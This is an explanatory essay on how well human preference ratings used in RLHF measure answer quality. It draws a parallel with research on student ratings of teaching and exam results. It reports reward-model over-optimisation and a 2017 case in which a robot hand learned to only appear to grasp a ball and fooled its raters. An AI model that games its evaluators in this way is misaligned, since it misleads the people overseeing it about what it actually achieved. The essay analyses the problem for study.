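# How well human preference ratings measure quality when AI assistants are trained on them

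## What a human rating stands for when an assistant is trained

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' output. Developers apply it to language models, which generate text, after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. A pre-trained model continues a text in whatever way that writing suggests, including harmful and useless ways. RLHF is one way developers turn such a model into an assistant like ChatGPT or Claude, which answers questions and follows instructions.

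A rating can be a number on a scale, a thumbs-up, or a choice between two answers. Many ratings come from annotators, who are paid to judge answers to questions that somebody else asked, and some come from people who use the assistant for their own purposes. In both cases, the developer wants good answers and uses people's opinions to judge which ones are good. For a short poem, opinion and quality may hardly differ. But an answer to a legal question or a long calculation can look right and be wrong, and the annotator may be unable to tell. How closely ratings track quality is therefore an empirical question, and researchers asked much the same one about students' ratings of their teachers long before anyone trained an assistant.

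### From comparisons to a trained model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early and unusually well documented use of RLHF. A group at OpenAI trained models to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit. They started with a model that had already learned to imitate the summaries that posters wrote of their own posts, and then followed three steps.

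The researchers first collected 64,832 comparisons, in each of which an annotator read a post and two summaries of it and chose the better summary. They used these to train a reward model, a language model modified to output a single number, so that the summaries annotators had chosen tended to score higher than the ones they had rejected. The summarising model then wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the summariser to write text that scored higher. Nobody needs to read the summaries at this stage, which makes the method affordable. A penalty kept the summariser close to its starting point, because the reward model had been trained on a limited range of summaries and its scores were unreliable for anything very different.

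A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns choices into numbers. It gives every answer a hidden score r and makes the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds that people choose one answer over another equals the difference between the answers' reward scores (*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, 2026). If A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 0.5, and e^0.5 is about 1.65, so people should choose A about 1.65 times as often as B, or in about 62 of 100 comparisons. A difference of 2 gives 88 out of 100, and equal scores give 50. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these predictions, so the scores have no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues set theirs at the average score of the posters' own summaries. The formula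 has no term for correctness, so a high score means only that people would often choose the answer, whatever their reasons.

Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on the method, thinks even this is an idealisation. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, he points out that preferences shift during and after data collection and depend on how the interface frames the choice. They can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce that pattern.

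Training on human preferences nonetheless worked well for summaries. Annotators preferred the output of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to the posters' own summaries 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. Some of the gain came from length, because the preference-trained models wrote longer summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the preference for their models dropped by about 5 per cent, but annotators still preferred their 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones about 65 per cent of the time.

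The group also tested how far summarisers could be optimised against a reward model. They trained a range of them against an earlier version of the reward model, some with a strong penalty for drifting and some with a weak one, and asked annotators to compare the results with the posters' summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human approval fell short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with summaries people liked less. Researchers call this over-optimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

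### The place of human ratings in 2026

Developers now use two other sources of reward alongside human ratings, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses all three together. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer against a known solution, and the result serves as the reward. For open-ended tasks, a developer can write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have another language model judge the answer on each one. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models built on preferences can be used for almost any task but can be opaque, whereas automatic checks are reliable but require an outcome that a machine can verify.

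Developers have shifted their use of human preference ratings towards tasks without a right answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says the preference stage shapes "taste well and correctness poorly" and reports that developers often skip it for reasoning and for agents that carry out tasks by themselves. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), preference ratings and rubrics remain the two dominant forms of supervision in fields without automatic checks.

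Developers can also create preference data without asking people, and language models now supply some of the choices. The RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, used no new human labels. Its developers took questions from an existing public dataset and scores from a freely available reward model, so any human judgement came from the data used to train that model. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert reports that the preference stage of Tülu 3, an open recipe, improved mathematics and coding as well as chat. Such a gain does not by itself show that people's opinions carry information about correctness, because developers can build a preference pair from a correct and an incorrect solution without a human rater.

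AI companies still use paid annotators. The system card of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's description of the model and its testing, mentions workers who help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". ConductAtlas, a site that records such provisions, reproduces the passage. According to Lambert, a typical contract for human data costs about half a million dollars, and the buyer throws away much of the first batches. Because companies keep this work private, outsiders cannot check whether a finished assistant reflects the instructions its annotators received, and they can hardly tell how much of its behaviour comes from human ratings.

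### Two gaps

An assistant trained in this way can go wrong in two places. Annotators may prefer the worse answer, which creates a gap between quality and the rating, or the reward model may mispredict what annotators would prefer, which creates a gap between the rating and the reward model. The fall in approval that Stiennon and colleagues observed is an example of the second gap, since the annotators themselves disliked the over-optimised summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also found a smaller example when they had people make small edits that improved a summary. When the edits also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time, so the model was more biased towards length than people were.

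*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes human ratings from the quality they are meant to measure, and gives an example in which the two differed. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball, and the raters approved. A reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would have rewarded the same behavior.

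Most of the precise results concern the gap between rating and reward model, because researchers can study it without hiring anyone. Gao and colleagues let a large reward model play the part of the human raters, took its scores as the truth, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised against the small models and watched both scores. The small model's score kept climbing, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n, the true score followed

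R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the original model's (it is the square root of a standard quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence), α stands for the early gain and β for the later damage. On this curve the true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they tolerated more pressure.

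Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in the newest work, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also account for the amount of data. They find that the attainable improvement grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence from the original model. Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the limit slowly. Read literally, the formula implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the limit set by data by about 40 per cent. The curve kept its shape when they made the simulated raters noisy enough to change about a third of the choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of decline in methods that train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

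None of these experiments can provide evidence about the gap between quality and the rating, because each treats some stand-in for the raters as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Collecting more comparisons averages out random mistakes by individual annotators, but not mistakes that most annotators share, and a larger reward model trained on more data will reproduce those shared mistakes more faithfully. How well human ratings measure quality depends on the annotators and the answers they rate, so it would remain uncertain even if every reward model were perfect.

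### Criterion, validity and reliability

Measuring that gap requires a standard to compare the rating with, and the right standard depends on why designers consult annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the system should behave. A rating given with authority, like a vote, cannot be mistaken in the ordinary sense. An independent check makes most sense for ratings used as evidence about facts, because those ratings can be wrong.

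Stiennon and colleagues hired annotators to extend the researchers' own judgement of what makes a good summary. They trained the annotators, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. The annotators could also check each summary readily because they had the whole post to read. The group identifies tasks that people cannot easily evaluate as a harder case for future work.

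In the theory of psychological testing, a criterion is an independent measure of the quality being rated, such as an exam result for teaching or a verified answer for a factual question. Validity is how well a rating measures what its user takes it to measure. It is usually reported as a validity coefficient, the correlation between rating and criterion, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Reliability is how closely repeated ratings of the same thing agree. In the formal model, an observed score is a true score plus random error, and reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores.

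In the summarisation project, two annotators who judged the same pair chose the same summary 72 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Taking the most common choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. The researchers' own judgments were an imperfect standard, since they agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, give or take 4 points, on a set of comparisons that several of them had judged.

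An unreliable yardstick makes any rating look worse than it is, and so does noise in the rating. The attenuation formula says by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the criterion)

If the true correlation between what a rating and an exam measure is 0.5, and their reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.37. This is 0.5 multiplied by the square root of 0.7 × 0.8, which is about 0.75. Even a perfect true correlation would therefore appear as only 0.75. A researcher who knows both reliabilities can reverse this calculation to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. The estimate assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If raters learn the exam results before they rate, good or bad luck in the exam can affect the ratings too, and the observed correlation may then be too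 high.

The correction for random error doesn't settle whether ratings are good enough for training. A developer can average many ratings to remove random error and bring their correlation with quality close to the true correlation, but not above it. High reliability also doesn't guarantee validity. If a thousand annotators all prefer the more confident answer, their ratings will agree closely even when that answer isn't better.

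### What selection by a rating brings

A small calculation shows how much the validity of ratings matters when they are used to choose answers. Suppose that answers vary in quality and in appeal, where appeal is everything that pleases a rater without making the answer better. The two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. A developer generates 16 answers, has them rated and keeps the one with the highest rating, which is best-of-n with n = 16.

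The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the highest-rated of 16 responses therefore raises quality by 1.77 times its correlation with the rating, called the validity, and raises appeal by 1.77 times its own correlation. If the rating is the plain sum of quality and appeal, its standard deviation is √2 and its validity is 1/√2, or 0.71, so quality and appeal each rise by about 1.25. If quality has a weight of 0.2 and appeal a weight of 1, the validity is 0.2/√1.04, or about 0.20, so quality rises by about 0.35 and appeal by about 1.73.

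| What the rating reflects | Validity | Change in quality | Change in appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 1.00 | +1.77 | 0 |
| Quality and appeal equally | 0.71 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Quality at weight 0.2, appeal at weight 1 | 0.20 | +0.35 | +1.73 |
| The same weights, with quality and appeal correlated at −0.3 | −0.10 | −0.18 | +1.73 |

The rating in this example contains no random error. All raters would give a particular answer the same score, so a reliability check would reveal no problem even at a validity of 0.20. Choosing from more answers improves quality little. With 1,000 answers instead of 16, the weak rating raises quality by about 0.64 and appeal by almost 3.2. Choosing between two answers with the equally weighted rating raises quality more (about 0.40) than choosing among 16 with the weak rating.

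As long as quality and appeal are independent and quality has some positive weight, selection never lowers quality. Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for a reward that equals the true value plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the true value must keep rising with the measured one, so something else must have caused the decline in their experiments. They suspect features that track quality only within a certain range. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, but a model that has learned "longer is better" from ordinary answers will keep applying that rule beyond it.

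The result in the bottom row of the table has a simpler cause. In that row, the answers that appeal to raters tend to be slightly worse, as might happen if hedging and admissions of doubt put raters off, so selecting on the rating makes the answers worse from the start. The developer sees only which answers people chose, so the ratings in the last two rows would look much alike. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs a criterion that does not come from the raters.

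## Student ratings and exam results in courses taught in parallel sections

Exams provide a criterion of this kind for university teaching. Nearly all colleges and universities in North America ask students to rate their teachers, usually in the last weeks of a course, and use the average ratings in decisions about hiring, promotion and dismissal. This practice is based on the assumption that students learn more from the teachers they rate highly. Since at least the 1940s, researchers have tested that assumption in courses large enough to be split into parallel classes, called sections, each with its own teacher.

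### The multisection study

Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, describe the ideal version of the design. Students are assigned at random to sections that all follow the same course outline. They rate their teacher before the final exam, which is the same for every section. The researcher then correlates the sections' average ratings with their average exam marks. A positive correlation means that sections with better-rated teachers tended to do better in the exam.

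This arrangement removes several rival explanations for a correlation between ratings and marks. If a researcher compared a statistics course with a drama course, students' interest in the subject could affect both. Because all sections take the same exam, a teacher cannot raise marks by setting an easy one. Averaging by section helps because able students may enjoy a course and do well in it whoever teaches it, which would affect a correlation across individual students.

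Universities rarely let researchers assign students to sections at random, so a section may do well because stronger students chose it. To adjust for this, some researchers predict each student's exam mark from earlier grades or an ability test, then average the differences between actual and predicted marks in each section. Despite the lack of random assignment, supporters and critics of student ratings have agreed that multisection studies are the best available test of whether ratings correspond to learning.

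The sample size in such a study is the number of sections. A course with 1,500 students in five sections gives five data points, each consisting of a section's average rating and average exam mark. Larger sections make these averages more precise but don't add teachers to compare.

### Two averages, .43 and .13

Cohen's *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (1981) was the first meta-analysis of this research, combining 41 studies that covered 68 courses. The average correlation with exam results was .43 for students' overall rating of the instructor and .47 for their overall rating of the course. A correlation of .43 implies that instructor ratings account for about 18 per cent of the variation in sections' exam results. Cohen concluded that the evidence strongly supported the validity of student ratings, and reviewers and handbooks for new lecturers repeated his conclusion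 for decades.

Cohen also found a higher correlation when teachers were full-time, when an outside examiner marked the tests, and when students knew their final grades before they rated the teacher. The last result complicates his conclusion, since a student who has just received a good grade may reward the teacher for it.

Almost thirty years later, Clayson (2009), in *Student Evaluations Of Teaching*, found only a small average relationship between ratings and learning, which did not hold for all teachers or disciplines. He concluded that the more objectively researchers measured learning, the less likely it was to be related to ratings. The average correlation was .33 when all studies had equal weight and .13 when studies with more sections had more weight. The weighted average is unreliable because Clayson entered Cohen's whole meta-analysis as a single study with 35 sections, and Uttl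 and colleagues call it meaningless for that reason. Clayson also noticed that correlations were smaller in studies with more sections.

### How far chance moves a small study

A correlation calculated from only a handful of sections can vary widely by chance. The second column of the table below gives the range that would contain about 95 per cent of results if ratings and learning were unrelated, assuming that section averages follow a normal distribution.

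| Number of sections | Range of 95% of results when the true correlation is zero | Average result if only positive ones appear in print |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −.88 to .88 | .42 |
| 10 | −.63 to .63 | .27 |
| 30 | −.36 to .36 | .15 |
| 100 | −.20 to .20 | .08 |

The published studies vary about as much as the table suggests. In two 1953 papers, each based on five sections of introductory psychology, A. W. Bendig found correlations of .89 and −.80. A later study of five trigonometry sections found a correlation of −.15, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −.91 to .84. Results from small studies vary almost as much when a real relationship exists. If the true correlation were .43, a study of ten sections could easily find a correlation anywhere from −.27 to .83.

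Random variation alone would make some results too high and others too low, and these errors would cancel out in the average. Selective publication can bias the average, because researchers may not submit disappointing results and editors may reject them. With five sections, a correlation has to exceed about .88 to be statistically significant at the usual level, so a journal that published only significant results would include studies of that size only if their correlations were that large.

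The last column of the table applies a milder rule, under which all positive results are published and no negative ones are. Five-section studies would then average .42, almost exactly Cohen's figure, even if ratings were unrelated to learning. The real selection was less complete, since Cohen's collection included negative results. Most of his studies also had more than ten sections. But under any rule that favours large positive correlations, the published average will be highest among the smallest studies.

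### The reanalysis of 2017

To find out whether this had happened, Uttl and colleagues needed the correlation and the number of sections for every study, but Cohen's article listed neither. They obtained a microfilm of his 1980 dissertation, found the correlations in an appendix, and went back to the original reports to count the sections. They dropped a few studies that broke Cohen's own rules, including two on military training and one in which Cohen had used students' opinions of how much they had learned instead of an exam.

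Cohen had given every study equal weight, so a course with five sections counted as much as one with 75. Uttl and colleagues first recalculated the average using a random-effects model, which gives larger studies more weight and allows the true correlation to differ between courses. Small studies still have a good deal of influence in such a model. In Uttl and colleagues' own later collection, the largest study had 38 times as many sections as the smallest but only about eight times the weight.

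They therefore applied several further corrections. The simplest was to keep only studies with at least 30 sections. Another, called limit meta-analysis, fits a curve to how correlations change with a study's precision and estimates the correlation in an infinitely large study. They applied the same methods to Clayson's data and to a 1989 meta-analysis by Kenneth Feldman, who had examined ratings of particular qualities such as preparation and clarity.

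Finally, they searched the literature again, up to January 2016, and found 97 multisection studies in 51 articles. For 34 of the studies, they had correlations adjusted for students' prior knowledge or ability.

| Data | Unweighted average | Random-effects average | Studies with 30 or more sections | Limit meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, rating of instructor | .43 | .38 | .27 | .27 |
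| Cohen, rating of course | .47 | .35 | .25 | .11 |
| Feldman, preparation and organisation | .57 | .43 | .11 | .05 |
| Clayson, rating of instructor | .33 | .29 | −.02 | .06 |
| New collection, all 97 studies | .28 | .23 | .10 | .12 |
| New collection, 34 studies allowing for ability | .25 | .16 | .08 | −.06 |

Giving the small studies less influence lowers nearly every estimate. Cohen's figure for instructors falls by over a third but stays clearly above zero, while most of the others fall close to zero. The 95 per cent interval around the final estimate runs from .03 to .21 for all 97 studies, and from −.17 to .07 for the 34 that adjusted for ability. Leaving out two of the 97 with extreme negative correlations hardly changed the corrected estimates.

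Uttl and colleagues concluded that students do not learn more from professors with higher ratings. Their evidence against a correlation near .43 between ratings and learning is stronger than their evidence that the correlation is zero. The estimate from all the studies is small and positive, and the case for zero depends on the 34 studies that adjusted for students' ability. Those studies cover about 1,040 sections, 394 of which come from three economics courses in one research project by Weinberg and Hashimoto. If ratings track learning less well in economics than in other subjects, the adjusted estimate is too low for those subjects.

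The same difficulty affects any statistical correction for study size. Small studies may have larger correlations because of selective publication or because they differ from large ones in subject, period or the teachers' experience, and the correction cannot distinguish between these explanations. For example, five of the ten largest studies in the new collection concern economics courses, whereas introductory psychology is common among the small ones.

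Even so, the gap between the old and new estimates makes a large practical difference. Suppose a university chose the best-rated of 16 teachers, as a developer might keep the best-rated of 16 answers. The chosen teacher's section would be expected to average 0.76 standard deviations above the mean on the exam if the validity coefficient were .43, but only 0.21 if it were .12.

### Who carried out the studies

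Uttl, Cnudde and White (2019), in *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, asked whether the results depended on who had done the research. Some researchers who conducted multisection studies had founded companies that sold rating forms, and others ran the university offices that administered the forms. Few had declared these interests, so two coders searched the articles, the researchers' other publications and their CVs. They then sorted the same 97 studies by the most serious conflict of interest they found.

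| Most serious interest of any author | Studies | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation selling rating forms | 15 | .57 | .41 to .70 |
| Administrator responsible for evaluating teachers | 24 | .33 | .21 to .45 |
| Office that evaluates teaching | 12 | .25 | .03 to .44 |
| Wrote a widely used rating form | 3 | .15 | −.16 to .43 |
| None found | 43 | .06 | −.04 to .16 |

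The groups of studies differ in much more than their authors' interests. The 15 studies in the top row come from the work of three researchers, John Centra, Peter Frey and Herbert Marsh, and nine of them had eight sections or fewer. All 15 appeared before 1981, when small studies were the norm. The average correlation was .31 for studies published before 1981 and .06 for later ones, and economists and business researchers did much of the later work. Since interest, date, size and subject changed together, we cannot tell from the table how much of the difference came from the interest itself.

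The small size of the studies would not by itself explain an average correlation of .57. If the true correlation were zero and only positive results from eight-section studies appeared in print, the average would be about .31. Either the selection was stricter than that, or the correlations were higher because of something about these courses or how the researchers measured ratings and learning. Researchers with an interest in favourable results didn't always get them. Wilbert McKeachie chaired a psychology department, had helped to write a rating form and supported the use of ratings, yet the correlations in five courses that he and his colleagues studied ranged from −.20 to .55.

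More recent work has mostly strengthened the critics' case without settling it. *Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning* (Gilbert and Gilbert, 2025) found a small negative relationship between ratings and an independent measure of learning, but it was an observational study in one field, veterinary medicine. A preprint, *Student Evaluations of Teaching Fail to Predict Learning* (2025), includes a new meta-analysis of 89 studies and reaches the conclusion in its title, but it had not passed peer review when it appeared.

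### The case for student ratings

Defenders of ratings have long relied on the multisection studies. Marsh (2007) wrote that these studies supported the validity of ratings more than perhaps any other research on them. Benton and Cashin (2012), in *Student Ratings of Teaching*, gave a similar summary for the IDEA Center, a nonprofit that sells a rating system. Wright and Jenkins-Guarnieri (2011) combined nine earlier meta-analyses, covering 193 studies, and found a small-to-medium effect overall. Pooling meta-analyses does not remove a bias they share, so their result cannot resolve the objection about small studies.

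After the 2017 reanalysis, Benton and Li (2019), in *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research*, proposed judging studies that challenge ratings by their internal validity, which is how well a study establishes the link it claims, and their external validity, which is how far the result applies elsewhere. There are fair doubts about the multisection evidence on both criteria. Students usually chose their own sections, and parallel sections exist mainly in large introductory courses, so the results may not hold for an advanced seminar. But these doubts apply to Cohen's .43 as much as to the later estimates near zero.

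Kulik (2001) gives the fullest version of the general defence in *Student Ratings*, although he wrote before the reanalysis and accepted Cohen's average. He also criticises the studies that opponents of ratings liked to cite. The best known, Rodin and Rodin (1972), found a correlation of −.75 in a calculus course. The students had rated teaching assistants who played a minor part in the course, and the assistants had marked their own students' work. A strict marker could therefore have seemed to produce less learning.

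Kulik adds that no other study had found so low a correlation, but Cohen's data included Bendig's −.80. In the same chapter, Kulik objects that a study of 13 teachers is too small for its correlation of .76 to be trusted, because the true value could lie anywhere in a range almost half a point wide. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to much of the evidence in favour of ratings, since more than a third of the studies behind Cohen's average had ten sections or fewer.

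His broader argument, which does not depend on exams, is that researchers should check whether ratings agree with several imperfect measures of teaching, because no perfect one exists. In one study, about 1,400 students rated their courses at the end of term and again a year after they graduated, and across 100 courses the two sets of ratings correlated at .83. Ratings also correlated at .93 or more with scores that researchers derived from students' written comments. In five studies, outside observers' judgements correlated with students' ratings at .50 on average.

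Most of this agreement is between different students, or between the same students' earlier and later ratings. It shows that ratings are reliable, in that they are stable and summarise what students think. The observers provide better evidence because they bring a separate view, but in the most careful of those studies they were themselves students on an educational psychology course. They watched each of 54 teachers for 18 to 24 hours and found the highly rated ones clearer, more enthusiastic and better at building rapport. Most people want these qualities in a teacher, but observing them does not show how much the class has understood.

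The case for ratings is stronger when they are used to help teachers improve. In the usual experiment, some teachers receive their students' ratings halfway through a course and others do not. Cohen combined 22 such comparisons in 1980 and found that feedback raised end-of-term ratings by about 0.1 of a point, or by about 0.3 when a consultant discussed the results with the teacher. Higher ratings cannot prove that the teaching improved, because it is uncertain how well ratings measure teaching. But Kulik also describes a 1979 experiment by Overall and Marsh in which students did better in the final exam if their teachers had received feedback and advice. Uttl and colleagues object to using ratings in decisions about jobs and pay, but accept that using them as feedback for teachers is uncontroversial.

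Ratings also tell a university how students experienced a course. Benton and Ryalls (2016), in *Challenging Misconceptions About Student Ratings of Instruction*, point out that students observe a teacher on many occasions, and they recommend using ratings as one of several sources of evidence. Linse (2017) attributes some of the problems with ratings to a lack of formal training in how to use and interpret them. A low correlation between ratings and exam marks is a problem when a promotion committee treats ratings as evidence of how much a class learned, but not when a university wants to know whether students were satisfied.

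The remaining disagreement is about how well exams measure good teaching. Kulik draws on the philosopher Michael Scriven, who argued that the teaching that produces the most learning is not always the best. A teacher can raise marks by putting so much pressure on students that they neglect their other courses, and a great teacher may change students' lives in ways no exam measures. A low correlation between ratings and exam results might then mean that the exam misses part of what the ratings measure.

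The exam may also be a noisy measure of the teacher's contribution. If teachers account for only a fifth of the variation in sections' exam averages, and students' ability and luck account for the rest, even a perfect measure of teaching would correlate with those averages at only √0.2, or about .45. An observed correlation of .12 would then correspond to a true one of about .27. This defence is weaker for the 34 studies that allowed for ability, because the top of their interval, .07, would rise only to about .16.

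Teachers can also raise scores on a common exam by coaching students for it, and students may forget the material soon afterwards. Some researchers have therefore measured teaching by students' results in later courses, and Uttl and colleagues cite two large studies in which students of highly rated teachers did worse in those courses.

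## Student ratings when students are assigned to teachers at random

Results in later courses are a fair test of a teacher only if the teacher's students were comparable with other teachers' students at the start. Most multisection studies couldn't guarantee this because students chose their sections. The US Air Force Academy and Bocconi University in Milan both assigned students to teachers at random and then required them to take further courses. Researchers could therefore compare a teacher's ratings with students' results both in that teacher's course and in later courses, which were mostly taught by other teachers.

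### Calculus at the US Air Force Academy

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used the records of 10,534 students who attended the Academy between 2000 and 2007. The registrar's algorithm first spread women evenly across the sections of a course, then male athletes, then everyone else, and placed students at random within each group. Carrell and West compared the real sections with thousands of simulated ones and found almost no evidence that stronger students were assigned to particular professors.

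Everyone who taught introductory calculus followed the same syllabus and gave the same exam. One professor marked the first question for all students and another marked the second, so a lenient professor could do little to raise their own class's grades. Calculus was a prerequisite for nine later courses in mathematics, physics and engineering, and even humanities majors had to take the later curriculum.

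To estimate a professor's effect on marks, known as value added, Carrell and West first predicted each student's marks from entrance tests, school record and other characteristics. They then divided the difference between actual and predicted marks into parts due to the professor, the section and the student. They could separate the first two because some professors taught several sections. For both calculus and the later courses the same students took, a professor one standard deviation above average raised marks by only about 0.05 of a standard deviation.

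Professors with higher ratings tended to have higher value added in calculus but lower value added in the later courses. Carrell and West ranked professors by students' ratings of how effectively the professor had helped them learn. This ranking correlated at .36 with value added in calculus and at −.31 with value added in the later courses. The correlations reversed in the same way for all six rating questions they report, including one about how much students had learned. The professor with the lowest value added in the later courses ranked sixth in the ratings.

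The estimate of this negative relation is imprecise. Each extra point on the effectiveness question was associated with later value added that was lower by 0.45 standard deviations (95 per cent interval about 0.06 to 0.84). That is a difference of roughly 0.02 standard deviations in students' marks.

The two relations are also less independent than they look. Carrell and West directly estimated how professors' two effects vary together. Their estimate implies a correlation of about −.15, which they could not distinguish from zero, yet the rankings of individual professors on the two measures correlate at −.68. Part of the difference comes from how the model handles chance differences between sections. It estimates that whatever makes a section do unusually well in calculus carries over almost completely to later courses. The model therefore attributes much of the success to the sections when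 a professor's students do well in both, and more of the difference to the professor when they do well in only one.

This pushes a professor's two scores in opposite directions. For a professor with five sections of 20 students, each of whom takes seven later courses, Carrell and West's variances imply a correlation of about −.4 between the scores even if the true effects are unrelated. A rating that tracked calculus marks but was unrelated to later learning would therefore still correlate negatively with the later scores. In the abstract of a 2008 version, which covered more subjects, Carrell and West claimed only that ratings were "poor predictors" of later achievement. Their evidence supports that weaker claim better than it supports a true negative relation.

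### Compulsory courses at Bocconi

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found the same reversal with a different method. According to a 2011 draft, they followed 1,206 students who entered Bocconi in 1998. The university drew new random classes for every compulsory course, so students who shared a mathematics teacher were usually split up for accounting. Classes in a course had the same syllabus and, within each degree programme, the same exam. But teachers marked their own students' papers, and a coordinator checked only for large discrepancies.

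Braga and colleagues calculated how well the students in each of 230 classes did in the other compulsory courses they took in the same term or later, allowing for sex, family income, school marks and an entry test. They removed differences associated with class size, the mix of students, the timetable and the room, and with the teacher's age, rank and research record. They treated what remained as the teacher's effectiveness. They separately calculated each class's effect on marks in the teacher's own course.

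A teacher who was one standard deviation more effective raised students' later marks by 0.086 of a standard deviation, or about 0.3 of a point on Italy's 0-to-30 scale. The average gap between the best and worst teachers of a course was 0.23 of a standard deviation. In another version from 2011, Braga and colleagues put that gap at 0.43, so the estimate seems to depend on how they calculated it.

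Students rated their teachers near the end of term, before the exam. Teachers who were one standard deviation more effective by the later criterion received overall quality ratings about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the 50th percentile to the 31st. But when the class effect on the teacher's own exam was one standard deviation higher, ratings were 0.24 of a standard deviation higher.

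Braga and colleagues had only one intake of students, so they saw each class once and could not fully separate the teacher's effect from chance differences between classes. At the Academy, chance differences between sections were about three times as large as differences between professors. But chance differences unrelated to ratings would weaken the measured relation, and a class that happened to have better students should get higher marks both in the current course and later. At Bocconi, teachers' estimated effects on current and later marks were negatively related. Because Braga and colleagues also estimated these two effects separately, their study is the better evidence that the reversal is real.

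### How current marks can rise while later marks fall

Suppose two calculus teachers have the same number of hours and, like the Academy's professors, see the exam in advance. The first spends most of the time practicing the kinds of questions on the exam with students. The second spends more time explaining why the methods work and sets harder exercises. The first class does better on the exam. Its students have also worked less and feel well prepared, so they rate their teacher higher.

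In the next course, students must use calculus on problems they haven't rehearsed, and the second class has the advantage. Its students could not consider this when they rated their teacher because they had not yet started it. The first teacher gained marks and popularity by leaving out something that neither the exam nor the rating form measured.

Braga and colleagues express this as a model in which a student's exam mark is

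mark = μ·h(e) + (1 − μ)·x

Here μ is the share of teaching that aims at understanding, and the rest is coaching for the exam. A student earns a mark of h(e) through effort e, while coaching gives everyone a mark of x, however little they work. Students choose their effort to maximise satisfaction, which equals their mark minus the burden of effort, e²/2η, where η is the student's ability. They then rate the teacher according to their satisfaction. The derivative of satisfaction with respect to μ is h(e) − x, so a move from coaching towards understanding raises satisfaction only for students who can earn more than x through their own effort.

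A student may even prefer the coach while getting a lower mark. If h(e) rises with the square root of effort, the effort students choose under a teacher who does no coaching lowers their satisfaction by the equivalent of a quarter of their mark. Suppose coaching is worth 21 out of 30. A student who could earn 26 by working under the other teacher would have a satisfaction of 19.5 there and prefers the coach, but one who could earn 30 would have 22.5 and prefers the other teacher.

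Some of the Bocconi data fit this account. In classes where more than about 27 per cent of students came from the top quarter on the entry test, the negative relation between ratings and effectiveness was only about a quarter as strong. Marks also varied more in the classes of effective teachers, as would be expected if marks in those classes depend more on each student's effort. Ratings were lower on cold and rainy days, which suggests that students' mood affects their ratings but is not evidence about effort or coaching.

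Similarly, Carrell and West found that professors with more than three years' experience had lower value added in calculus but higher in later courses. They suggest that newer professors may keep closer to the tested material, although they call their explanations speculative.

Lenient marking cannot explain the results at the Academy, because professors there marked jointly. Dropout is also an unlikely explanation. At the Academy, professors' rank and experience did not predict which students left, and at Bocconi, including the roughly 10 per cent of students without complete records hardly changed the estimates.

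A more serious alternative explanation is that students work harder after a bad course to make up for a low mark, which makes a poor teacher look effective later. Braga and colleagues adjusted for students' earlier marks and got very similar estimates of effectiveness. This makes the catch-up explanation less likely, but the check would miss extra effort by students whose marks had not suffered. Carrell and West also suggest that students whose teacher coached them may expect the next teacher to do the same, and so study too little. The first teacher would still have harmed later results, but through students' habits. Neither study recorded what teachers did in class, so the evidence for coaching remains indirect.

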